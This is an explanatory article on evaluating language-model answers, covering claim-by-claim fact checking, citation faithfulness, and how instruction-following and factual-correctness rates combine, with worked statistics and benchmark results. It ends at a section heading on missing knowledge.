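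In a study by Valjakka and colleagues, one person labelled 900 answers for factual correctness and a second labelled 300 of them, with agreement of 0.81 (kappa). Seven models then judged the answers under different instructions. GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the first person had judged correct when the instructions described faithfulness, but only 40 when they described factual correctness. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 and 24, so it apparently applied a standard of factual correctness both times. The researchers conclude that a judge's capability doesn't determine which standard it applies, and that the instructions have to state that a detail missing from the reference is not an error.

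### What a citation shows

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the user's purpose. Readers may take a citation as a sign that a claim is true, but a working link shows only that the source exists. An old study of a few patients might fully support a sentence about a drug and still be a poor basis for taking the drug.

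Annotators can judge, sentence by sentence, whether the passages an answer cites support it. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes an exercise in which trained assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, compared each sentence with the passage it cited and marked the support as full (scored 1), partial (0.5) or none (0).

A source can support an answer without having played any part in producing it, because a model can answer from what it learned in training and then attach a passage that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization and report that up to 57% of citations lacked citation faithfulness, meaning real reliance on the cited document. Citation faithfulness concerns how the model arrived at the answer, whereas faithfulness in the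 sense used so far concerns what the answer contains.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's answer came from the supplied passages or from its memory. They took a fact that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false fact had used the passages, and one that gave the original had used its memory. A program classified the answers, and the majority verdict of three human annotators matched the program's on 83% of a sample.

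Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. The four larger models still attached a citation to at least 89% of those claims. The rates also depended on the size of the edit. For one model, the share of claims from memory rose from 8.5% when the false date was a few years off to 17.6% when it was more than a century off, perhaps because an absurd date is easier to reject. These answers were still correct, since a model that ignored a falsified passage gave the right date, but the citations could mislead a reader who treats them as a record of where the answer came from.

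### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer may be right in some places and wrong in others, and so may a single sentence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) found that 40% of sentences from an early version of ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information. Researchers therefore check individual claims instead of whole answers. For example, "The air pressure on the summit of Everest averages 331 hPa, half the pressure at sea level, and the view is unforgettable" contains two claims to check, the pressure and the comparison with sea level, and one opinion. The comparison is wrong because 331 hPa is about a third of the pressure at sea level.

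1. **Split the answer into claims.** The sentence contains one claim about the average pressure, one about how it compares with sea level, and one about the view.
2. **Drop what needs no checking.** The remark about the view is an opinion, so it goes.
3. **Find evidence.** The checker looks up the average pressure at the summit and at sea level.
4. **Label each claim.** The evidence supports the average and contradicts the comparison.
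5. **Aggregate.** One of two claims is supported, so the score is 0.5.

Each step can go wrong. Splitting often produces claims that make no sense alone, such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which leaves out who he is. It can also count the same fact several times. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that an earlier method turned one phrase about a museum, Longwood House, into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". If the house were not a museum, three of the four would be false.

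Current models seem to split text into claims fairly well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the original, and another 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense.

Some claims lose their meaning when split into smaller ones. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without learning whether the victory strengthened the reputation. Causal claims in science have the same structure, so a checker has to keep them whole.

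Methods also differ in which claims they check. Min and colleagues' annotators marked off-topic facts as irrelevant and did not check them, but the published scores still count those facts in the total. Song and colleagues extract only verifiable claims, leaving out advice, fiction and opinion. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. Three human raters preferred the resulting lists of claims to those of an earlier method in 93% of comparisons.

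A claim labeled "unsupported" is not necessarily false. Song and colleagues had three people check 320 claims, each against up to ten Google results. They found 55% supported and only 2.8% contradicted. The remaining 42% were inconclusive, mostly because the results didn't mention some part of the claim. For example, a search is unlikely to show whether Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. The researchers then merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category for their automatic scoring. If a model scores 55% on this measure, far fewer than 45% of its claims may therefore be false.

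### One false claim in twelve

The simplest way to combine the labels is factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. For an answer $y$ with a set of claims $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, Min and colleagues define it as

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y}\mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if not. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answered. The original test used biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. Based on human annotators' labels, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%.

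The alternative is a strict rule under which one false claim fails the whole answer. Suppose a longer answer to the Everest question makes twelve claims, including claims about the boiling point, the pressure, some physics and the year of the first ascent. The table shows four versions of this answer.

| Version | True claims | Precision | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 12 | 1.00 | Pass |
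| First ascent dated 1954 instead of 1953 | 11 | 0.92 | Fail |
| Boiling point given as 355 K | 11 | 0.92 | Fail |
| Nine claims wrong | 3 | 0.25 | Fail |

The strict rule gives the second and fourth versions the same verdict, although the second only has a slip in an aside and the fourth is mostly wrong. Precision separates those two but gives the second and third the same score, even though the third gets wrong the one thing the user asked for. To address this, *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes metrics that account for each claim's importance. A simpler remedy is to grade the claim that answers the question separately from the rest.

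Long answers are also less likely to pass the strict rule, just as requests with many constraints tend to lower ISR. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with twelve claims passes 54% of the time. A model could therefore have a low correctness rate because it writes long answers. The correctness rate counts whole answers, so it needs a rule for when an answer passes, and the choice of rule matters for any comparison with instruction following.

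Min and colleagues state that their score assumes nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies because these meet the assumptions reasonably well, but much of science does not meet them.

### Why precision rewards short answers

Precision is the share of claims that are true, however few there are, so a model can raise its score by making only the claims it is surest of. An answer that says only "Everest is a mountain" scores 1.00. Declining to answer also helps, because FActScore leaves out prompts the model declines. ChatGPT declined 14% of the biographies, which probably improved its score. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those at the start, so a model that stops early has an advantage.

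Two models can have the same precision but produce very different numbers of supported facts. By Min and colleagues' automatic estimate, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna both had a precision of around 40%. Alpaca's biographies contained about 17 facts on average and Vicuna's about 46, so Alpaca gave roughly 7 supported facts and 10 unsupported ones per biography, while Vicuna gave roughly 18 and 28. Which model is better depends on whether the reader minds missing facts or false ones more.

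VeriScore, Song and colleagues' metric, adds a measure of quantity. If $S$ is the number of supported claims in an answer, $|C|$ is now the number of verifiable claims, and $K$ is the number of supported claims needed for full marks on quantity, then

$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right)$$

$$F_1@K = \begin{cases}\dfrac{2PR_K}{P + R_K} & \text{if } S > 0\\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } S = 0\end{cases}$$

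$P$ is precision and $R_K$ is called recall. $F_1@K$ is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. A model's VeriScore is the average $F_1@K$ over all its answers in a subject area. With $K = 12$, four answers would score as follows.

| Verifiable claims | Supported | $P$ | $R_K$ | $F_1@K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 11 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
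| 24 | 16 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The single-claim answer no longer scores highest, but an answer with eight unsupported claims scores higher than one with six claims that are all supported. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the metric favours longer outputs. They set $K$ to the median number of claims in all the models' answers, so a brief answer loses marks when other models' answers contain more claims, whether or not the user wanted more. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote about half as many sentences as another and scored 43.5 against 56.0, mainly because of lower recall. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes $K$ as the median number of supported claims instead. This can only lower $K$ or leave it the same, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

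Recall here also counts claims without checking that the right ones are present, so an answer with twelve true claims about the history of Everest and none about boiling water would score 1.00.

### Omissions and errors

An answer can leave out something important without containing a false claim. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that was accurate about her exclusion from the succession but never explained how she came to be queen. One of Xu and colleagues' experts compared two answers to the question of why people go bald on top of the head. The expert preferred the answer that gave two causes to the one that gave a single theory, but added that both had missed genetics.

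*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) counted omissions and errors separately in AI answers about cancer research. Three experts and four models answered the same questions about each of 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice causes breast cancer in humans. For 75 of each model's written answers, the researchers combined the three experts' answers into a reference and examined by hand how the model's answer differed from it.

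They sorted the differences into three kinds. Omissions were points the experts made that were missing from the model's answer. Hallucinations or distortions were statements the paper did not support. Supported additions were points in the model's answer that the experts had left out but the paper supported. The table gives the number of answers with each kind of difference.

| Model | Omissions | Hallucinations or distortions | Supported additions |
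|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 0 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 2 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 0 | 62 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66 | 7 | 62 |

The four models' answers included 246 points that were missing from the experts' answers. Only nine were errors. The papers supported the other 237, including some important points that the experts had missed, so the researchers would have been wrong to count every addition as an error.

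Each model's answer was compared with the combined work of three experts who had tended to notice different things, so the omissions are less alarming than they look. A single expert would have left out a good deal too. Most omissions were minor, although the models' answers often lacked any comment on sample size. Errors were rare, but some were worse than any of the omissions. One answer from GPT-5 Nano contained the false claim that a study lacked appropriate controls and called this a critical flaw. A combined count of omissions and errors would have hidden this difference in severity.

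The study checked the models' statements against the papers, so it measured faithfulness to those papers. That measure suits questions about what a paper reports, but an addition that the paper supports would still be false if the paper were wrong on that point.

When instruction following and factual correctness are rated separately, an omission usually counts against instruction following because it makes the answer incomplete. It becomes a factual error when the missing detail changes whether the remaining claim is true. For example, "Water boils at 373 K" is correct at sea level, but leaving out "at sea level" makes it false as an answer to a question about Everest.

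### Scientific claims that resist a simple verdict

Scientists may not agree on what is true. In the breast cancer study, the three experts each gave a different answer to 26 of 336 multiple-choice questions. In four cases, one expert found that a paper supported the idea that the virus causes cancer and another found that the paper refuted it. No annotator can mark "the virus causes breast cancer" true or false with any authority, but they can mark claims about the evidence. It is true that studies conflict and that the link is unconfirmed, and false that the link is established. An answer to a contested question is therefore correct if it accurately describes the state of the evidence.

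Checking whether an answer is factually correct means looking for evidence both for and against it, because a search for support alone can make a disputed finding look settled. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) describes a task in the TREC BioGen 2025 exercise that requires systems to find both supporting and contradicting citations for a biomedical claim.

Results also go out of date. Until the mid-1950s, textbooks gave the number of human chromosomes as 48, but the correct number is 46. A model that repeats 48 from an old book reports its source accurately, but its answer is wrong unless the user asked for the figure in a 1950 textbook. If the model learned the old figure before the new one existed, that explains the mistake but doesn't make the answer correct. The annotator should use the best evidence available on the day of the rating and record that date, because a later annotator may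 reach a different verdict on the same answer.

Many useful scientific statements are approximations that are true only within a range. Physics students learn that the time a pendulum takes to swing does not depend on how wide the swing is. This is off by about 0.2% for a swing of 10 degrees to either side, and by 18% for a swing of 90 degrees. The statement is correct in an answer about a grandfather clock and wrong in one about a pendulum released from horizontal. Evaluators can avoid arguments by setting a tolerance before anyone rates the answers. For the Everest question, a tolerance of one kelvin either way would allow for the seasons.

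A model may report each finding accurately and still draw too strong a conclusion. One of the papers assessed in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* was a review that correlated changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer, which cannot show that the people who developed cancer had been exposed to the suspected virus. The two Gemini models nevertheless gave the paper 8 and 10 out of 10 on a list of criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. According to the researchers, the models had understood the paper but were far too generous in judging whether it met the criteria. An annotator who checks only the reported findings would miss this kind of error, because a claim of proof can be false even when the correlation behind it is reported correctly.

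Finally, an answer can reach a true result by false reasoning. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 correctly gives 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3. Similarly, a model might answer the Everest question with "345 K, because the air on the summit is so cold". The temperature is right, but the actual cause is low pressure. This answer would pass if judged by agreement with a reference, fail under the strict rule, and score 0.5 on precision. Separate verdicts for the result and the explanation are more useful. The true result may be enough for a user who asked only for a temperature, though the false explanation is still an error. But if the user asked why water boils at 345 K there, the answer is wrong because the explanation is what they asked for.

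## Reading the two rates together

Suppose every answer is rated accurately on whether it follows the instruction and whether it is factually correct. The following rate is the share of answers that follow the instruction, the correctness rate is the share that are factually correct, and the gap is the following rate minus the correctness rate. The joint rate is the share of answers that both follow the instruction and are correct. In general, the following and correctness rates are not enough to determine the joint rate.

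### The four cells

Every answer falls into one of four cells. The letters stand for the number of answers in each.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Follows | $a$ | $b$ |
| Does not follow | $c$ | $d$ |

If there are $n$ answers in total, the following rate $I$ (for "instruction"), the correctness rate $F$ (for "factual") and the joint rate $J$ are

$$I = \frac{a+b}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{a+c}{n}, \qquad J = \frac{a}{n}$$

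In the gap, the answers that pass both tests cancel out:

$$I - F = \frac{(a+b)-(a+c)}{n} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

The gap therefore depends only on cells $b$ and $c$, which hold the answers that pass one test and fail the other. Among the four short answers to the Everest question, B ("About 373 K, assuming an air pressure of 337 hPa") raises the gap and C ("About 72 °C") lowers it. Answer A passes both tests and answer D fails both, so neither affects it.

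A gap of zero means the mixed cells are equal in size, but both may be large. Here are two invented models, each with 200 answers.

| | Both | Only follows | Only correct | Neither | $I$ | $F$ | Gap | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 135 | 5 | 5 | 55 | 70% | 70% | 0 | 67.5% |
| Model Y | 80 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 0 | 40% |

Models X and Y have the same instruction-following rate and the same correctness rate, but about two-thirds of X's answers pass both tests, compared with only two-fifths of Y's. Most of X's answers either pass both tests or fail both, while Y's almost always pass at least one, but most pass only one.

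Subtracting one rate from the other is valid only if both cover the same answers. If an evaluator counts refusals in the instruction-following rate but not in the correctness rate, the two rates have different denominators, so refusals should be left out of the table.

### What two rates reveal about the joint rate

Someone who knows only $I$ and $F$ can still put limits on $J$:

$$\max(0,\; I+F-1) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(I, F)$$

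The upper limit holds because every answer that passes both tests also passes each one. For the lower limit, take models X and Y. For each model, 30% of answers do not follow the instructions and 30% are incorrect. Even if no answer fails both tests, only 60% fail at least one, so at least 40% must pass both. Model Y is at this lower limit, and model X is close to the upper limit of 70%.

The two rates limit the joint rate to a narrow range when either is close to 100%. If 98% of answers follow the instructions and 60% are correct, the joint rate is between 58% and 60%. If both rates are 50%, the joint rate could be anything from 0% to 50%. Publishing the joint rate $J$ removes this uncertainty and lets readers calculate the remaining shares from $I$ and $F$. The share of answers that only follow the instructions is $I - J$, the share that are only correct is $F - J$, and the share that do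 neither is $1 - I - F + J$.

### How precisely a sample measures the gap

Suppose that an evaluator rates 200 answers with these results.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | 110 | 60 | 170 |
| Does not follow | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The instruction-following rate is 85%, the correctness rate is 60% and the joint rate is 55%. The gap between the first two rates is (60 − 10) / 200, or 25 percentage points.

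Another 200 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different gap. To estimate how different, score each answer +1 if it only follows, −1 if it is only correct and 0 otherwise. The gap is the average of these scores, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Here that is $\sqrt{70 - 12.5}\,/\,200$, or about 3.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 18 to 32 points, so chance in the choice of questions is a poor explanation for this gap.

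This is the standard error of a paired difference, because the same answers received both ratings. Treating the two rates as coming from separate samples would give 4.3 points. That figure is too high because answers that follow the instruction are also more likely to be correct in this example, so the two rates tend to rise and fall together from sample to sample. If answers that followed the instruction were less likely to be correct, the separate-samples figure would be too low.

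The two rates alone are not enough to calculate the standard error of the gap, which is another reason to publish the cells. Models X and Y have the same rates and a gap of zero, but the standard error is 1.6 points for X and 5.5 for Y. Neither standard error accounts for mistakes by the raters.

### Similar joint rates, opposite failures

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes enough figures to rebuild the cells for 15 models. The leaderboard is a set of four factuality tests from Google, one of which, FACTS Multimodal, has about 1,500 questions about images. For each question, people listed the relevant facts and marked some as essential. A model then judged each answer on two criteria. An answer passes on coverage if it includes the essential facts, and on "no contradiction" if nothing in it conflicts with the listed facts, the image or common knowledge.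 Cheng and colleagues count an answer as accurate only if it passes both, so their accuracy score is a joint rate.

Coverage can stand in for whether an answer addresses the request, though it is not quite the same as instruction following. The last four columns of this table come from the subtractions described earlier. All figures are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points.

| Model | Coverage | No contradiction | Both | Only covers | Only free of contradiction | Neither | Gap |
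|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59.9 | 64.7 | 44.1 | 15.8 | 20.6 | 19.5 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.4 | 57.3 | 46.1 | 22.3 | 11.2 | 20.4 | +11.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 51.1 | 39.2 | 22.9 | 11.9 | 26.0 | +11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 57.8 | 32.0 | 25.7 | 32.1 | 6.3 | 35.9 | +25.8 |

Newer models have replaced all four, but the comparison is still useful. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have joint rates two points apart, less than the published margin of error of about 3.5 points on each, but their mixed cells are nearly reversed. When only one test was failed, GPT-5 had usually left out something essential, while Gemini 3 Pro had usually covered the essentials and added something false. A developer who saw only the accuracy scores would have no reason to treat the two models differently.

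Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus show the opposite problem. Their gaps are almost identical, but Gemini's joint rate is seven points higher. Nearly all of the difference between the models is in the shares of answers that pass both ratings or fail both, and these shares don't affect the gap.

Under Cheng and colleagues' definitions, coverage is partly a test of truth, which affects which answers fall in each cell. One question asks for the genus of a butterfly, and a model answered *Thymelicus* instead of *Racta*. The judge failed this answer on both counts. Under the truth-neutral definition of following, the answer does what the user asked but gets the fact wrong, so it belongs among the answers that only follow. The "only covers" column therefore leaves out some of the plainest cases of a clear but false answer.

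That column also includes some very small mistakes. One model, asked to describe a mural, covered all four essential facts but wrote that the artist's name was in white text when it was in black. The answer failed on contradiction, as it would have if the model had described a different mural.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the judge with human raters. The judge failed 36% of the answers that people had marked as covering the essential facts, but 18% of those that people had found free of contradictions. Because the judge was stricter on coverage, the real gaps may be higher than the table shows, and GPT-5's small negative gap might be positive.

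### Two scientific tests with opposite gaps

In scientific work, a user may need to know a model's assumptions, units and method as well as its result. *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models supply these when told to. It attaches one or more constraints, from a fixed list of ten, to each of 334 university-level problems in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Some constraints concern the conditions under which a solution holds, such as its assumptions and range of validity. Others concern terminology and symbols, or require a particular numerical or experimental method.

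A model's answer gets one verdict for correctness, based on a reference solution, and one for each constraint. To pass a constraint, the answer must contain explicit evidence tied to the problem. The units constraint, for instance, requires it to give units for the main variables, keep them consistent and include a short unit check. The prompt tells the model what evidence must appear. Programs check what they can, and two model judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, decide the rest. An answer passes a constraint only if both judges agree, and the judges are told not to fill in missing steps.

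Strong models solved more than 80% of the 334 problems, or at least 268. On the 274 problems with several constraints, however, the best model met every constraint only 29.6% of the time. These percentages have different denominators, but we can still calculate the minimum number of answers that were correct but broke a constraint. Even if a strong model solved all 60 single-constraint problems, at least 208 of its correct answers are among the other 274. At most 81 of those 274 answers meet every constraint, so at least 127 of them, or 46%, are correct but break a constraint. The gap on these problems is therefore −46 points or lower.

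GPT-5.2 met every constraint in 55.2% of problems with two constraints, 29.9% with three, 14.6% with four and 5.9% with five. This decline is steeper than it would be if GPT-5.2 met each constraint independently with the same probability, in which case 55.2% for two would imply about 23% for five. Su and colleagues think models struggle to keep track of several requirements while they work through a solution. Problems with more constraints may also contain harder constraints, and relatively few problems have five, so the 5.9% figure is less certain.

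The judges needed adjustment before their verdicts were usable. With the original prompts, GPT-5.1 gave a compliance score of 68.7% and Gemini 3 Flash gave 88.0%. Their verdicts differed on at least one constraint in 19 of 50 sampled problems. In one biology problem, both accepted the calculation but differed on whether the symbols $S_1$ and $S_2$ each needed a stated meaning and unit, or whether a general definition of $S$ was enough. Su and colleagues rewrote the prompts to settle such questions, using separate problems that did not count towards the results. The scores moved to 79.1% and 81.4%, narrowing the gap from 19.3 points to 2.3. This shows that the judges now apply similar standards, although people might apply different ones.

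*SciMIF* reports all four cells for a test with a very different result. The researchers took 2,527 problems from existing scientific datasets, just over a quarter of them with images, and added constraints that left the correct answer unchanged. Some constraints are scientific, such as a required unit, a valid chemical name or a given number of atoms. Others are general, such as all-lowercase text or a machine-readable format. A specialised model judged correctness without penalising broken constraints. Programs made the final decision on most constraints, and GPT-4.1 judged the others.

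For every model, fewer than 30% of answers were correct and met all the constraints. About 20% were correct but broke at least one constraint, and for several models more than 30% met every constraint but were wrong. GPT-5.2 met all the constraints in about 66% of its answers. Since fewer than 30% were also correct, more than 35% must have met the constraints but been wrong. If about 20% were correct but broke a constraint, its instruction-following rate is at least 15 points higher than its correctness rate.

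The researchers also measured how closely the two verdicts go together, using the phi coefficient:

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Phi is 1 if the verdicts always match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are always opposite. Across six models it ranged from 0.01 to 0.21. The relationship was statistically significant for five of the six, but with more than 2,500 answers even a weak relationship can be. Whether an answer met its constraints was therefore a weak predictor of whether it was right.

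### Why the sign of the gap changes

The gap is strongly negative in *SciIF* and positive in *SciMIF*, mainly because "following" is much harder to achieve in *SciIF*. The answer "About 345 K, assuming an air pressure of 337 hPa" does everything the Everest question asks for, but it would fail the *SciIF* constraint on units because it contains no unit check.

Take 100 invented answers to the Everest question, of which 65 are correct, and apply three standards of following to them.

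| An answer follows if it | Answers that follow | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| gives a boiling point | 95 | +30 |
| also uses kelvin and states a pressure | 80 | +15 |
| also includes a unit check | 40 | −25 |

The answers and the model's knowledge are the same in every row, and only the rating standard changes. Depending on the standard, the model seems either to follow instructions well but know little, or to know more than it can put into its answers.

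The choice of judge can have the same effect. If a model's correctness rate were 80%, the two judges' original compliance scores in *SciIF* would give gaps of −11 and +8 points for the same answers.

A stricter standard of correctness, such as failing an answer for one false claim, lowers the correctness rate and so raises the gap. If following an instruction is defined to require a true answer, the gap on factual questions can never be positive.

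Strictness explains only part of the difference between the two scientific tests. The questions in *SciMIF* were also harder for the models, none of which got more than about half of them right. The constraints can also affect correctness. *SciMIF* compared GPT-5.2 and a large Qwen model with and without the added constraints, and both were generally more accurate without them. An evaluator who measures correctness on plain questions and instruction following on constrained ones will therefore tend to understate the gap between the two rates.

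### Correctness among well-formatted answers

Some studies measure correctness only for answers that pass a format check. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions about the conclusions of 100 medical reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses evidence on treatments. The models received the studies behind each review and answered questions such as whether a treatment made an outcome more common. They could explain their reasoning, but the final answer had to match one of five options exactly: higher, lower, no difference, insufficient data or uncertain effect.

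Polzak and colleagues call the share of valid final answers the instruction-following rate. Eight of the 24 models scored below 60% on it, and only two scored 100%. On average, 58.1% of the valid answers were correct. In terms of the cells, this figure is

$$\frac{J}{I} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The correctness rate among answers that follow the instructions can differ from the rate among all answers. In the worked example with 200 answers, 110 of the 170 answers that follow the instructions are correct, or 65%, compared with 60% of all 200.

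A program compared each final answer with the reviewers' conclusion and counted invalid answers as wrong, so the study's accuracy score is a joint rate, the share of answers that were both valid and correct. A model that gave valid answers half the time and got 58% of those right would score 29%. One medical model, OpenBioLLM 8B, never gave a valid answer, so its score of zero doesn't measure its medical knowledge. The gap between instruction following and correctness can't be calculated, because nobody checked whether the invalid answers contained the right conclusion. A model that wrote "no significant difference" would get no credit even if the reviewers had found no difference.

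At 58.1% accuracy, about two in five valid answers were wrong, so format was not the only problem. One question asked whether a school policy of daily testing led to more coronavirus infections than ten days of isolation. The reviewers considered the evidence too uncertain to say, partly because many test results were missing. All 24 models got it wrong. DeepSeek V3, the most accurate model overall, answered "no difference" based on infections with symptoms, although the question was about all laboratory-confirmed infections. Its answer passed the format check, but a person judging whether it addressed the question might well have failed it.

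Rates that leave out some answers can also change which model looks better. In another FACTS test, models answer factual questions from memory and may decline. OpenAI's o3 got 57.0% of all the questions right and GPT-5 got 55.7%, but GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the time and o3 declined 1.9%. Of the questions they attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 got 58.2%. Both comparisons are legitimate, although the one based on attempted questions, like FActScore, can reward a model for declining.

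### What each cell suggests

An answer that follows the instruction but is factually wrong usually means that the model interpreted the request correctly and got the content wrong, so the evaluator should examine the model's knowledge, sources and reasoning. It helps to read some of these answers before drawing conclusions, because the errors may range from a boiling point that is off by 28 kelvin to a misdescribed signature on a mural. If the instruction-following test covers only format, the cell will also include answers to the wrong question, like DeepSeek V3's.

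When an answer is correct but doesn't follow the instructions, the scores for individual constraints are the most useful guide to what went wrong. In *SciIF*, GPT-5.2 passed the constraint on experimental methods 94% of the time, but passed those on units and range of validity only 38% and 33% of the time. It could evidently describe a procedure, but it often left out the short statements that let a reader check a result. Su and colleagues also use a looser scoring mode that requires only the main evidence for each constraint. A model that scores much better in this mode is mostly leaving out secondary details, while one that scores badly in both modes is missing the main evidence too.

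Some broken constraints hardly matter. In a physics problem from *SciMIF*, a model had to find a range for a resistance and write its whole answer in lowercase. It found the right range but failed because it used capital letters for some symbols. The problem used $R$ for that resistance and $r$ for the internal resistance of the power source, so a physicist would probably prefer the failed answer to an all-lowercase one, which would have given both quantities the same symbol.

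Other answers in this cell are correct because they say little. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, give the example of a user who asks for the main reasons why a company's revenue fell. The reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue," is not false, but it contains no reasons. If many answers look like this, the model may be too cautious, and further training on formatting will not help.

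Answers that fail both tests are the hardest to interpret. A single mistake may be responsible, as when a model misreads the question and then makes a false statement about something else, or the answer may have two unrelated faults that need separate fixes. Comparing the joint rate with $I \times F$, the value it would have if the two verdicts were independent, gives a clue. In the worked example, $I \times F$ is 51% and the joint rate is 55%, so failures occur together a little more often than they would by chance. Hard questions could cause this, because they make both kinds of failure more likely. So could a test that counts one mistake twice, as FACTS Multimodal did with the butterfly.

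### Separate scores, a gate or a single score

Evaluators can publish the two rates separately, combine them into one number, or give an answer credit on one test only if it passes the other.

Separate scores keep the most information, especially when reported with the joint rate. *MMIFEvol*, a benchmark for instructions that involve images, is partly a response to tests that combine solving a task and following constraints into one metric, which misstates how well a model follows instructions. It uses three metrics instead. However, separate scores may not produce a ranking. GPT-5 does better than Gemini 3 Pro on contradictions but worse on coverage, so a reader choosing between them must decide which matters more.

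Combining the two rates into a single score settles that decision in advance. The simplest such score is a weighted average, $wI + (1-w)F$, where $w$ is the weight given to instruction following. Any such average gives models X and Y the same score of 70%, although X produces far more answers that pass both tests. The weights also determine which failures lower the score least. When Su and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on similar problems, they based 70% of the reward on meeting constraints and 30% on correctness, so a wrong answer that met every constraint received more than twice the reward of a right answer that met none.

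A gate suits cases where an answer that fails either test is useless. When both verdicts are yes or no, the gated score is the joint rate. It therefore distinguishes X from Y, but it doesn't show which test a model tends to fail.

FACTS Grounding, an older test from the same leaderboard, shows how a gate works. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a document and a request, and the model has to answer using only the document. Three model judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate the answer's faithfulness, meaning whether the document supports everything in it. On its own, this test would reward vague answers like the one about revenue, so the same judges also rate whether each answer adequately addresses the request. If all three rate it inadequate, the answer is ineligible and counts as inaccurate.

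Jacovi and colleagues report that this check lowered scores by 1% to 5%. It also moved an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash into first place, because that model's score fell from 85.6% to 83.6% while Gemini 1.5 Flash's fell from 85.8% to 82.9%. Each score has a margin of error of nearly two points, so the order of the two models was uncertain both before and after the check.

Publishing the scores before and after the gate is good practice because the difference between them is $F - J$, with faithfulness to the document in place of correctness. This difference is the share of answers that were faithful but ineligible, which was about 2.9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0% for its rival. A reader would also need the share of eligible answers to work out the other cells.

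These percentages are probably too low, because the judges were poor at recognising ineligible answers. Jacovi and colleagues tested them on 450 answers with reference labels, presumably from people. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for the two labels) of 60.9 out of 100. With the prompts the researchers chose, the judges were right 67% to 70% of the time. The published error rates imply that two thirds of the answers had the same label, so a judge that always chose that label would have been right 67% of the time.

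The judges also did worse on the less common label, missing between 63% and 81% of the answers that had it. That label must be "ineligible", because the gate removed so few answers. All three judges had to agree before the gate removed an answer, so it could catch at most what the weakest judge caught, or about 19% of the ineligible answers in that test. Jacovi and colleagues required agreement so that the gate would remove only the worst answers and the benchmark would still mainly test faithfulness. Cheng and colleagues kept the gate in the second version, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judges.

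## Why models produce answers that pass one test and fail the other

Answer B, which follows the instruction but is false, can have different causes, and an evaluator who wants to fix the problem has to find out which one produced it. The model may never have learned the boiling point of water on Everest, in which case it needs a source to consult. Or it may have learned the boiling point but made an error converting it to kelvin, in which case it needs practice at handling several requirements at once.

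### Missing knowledge and the reward for guessing

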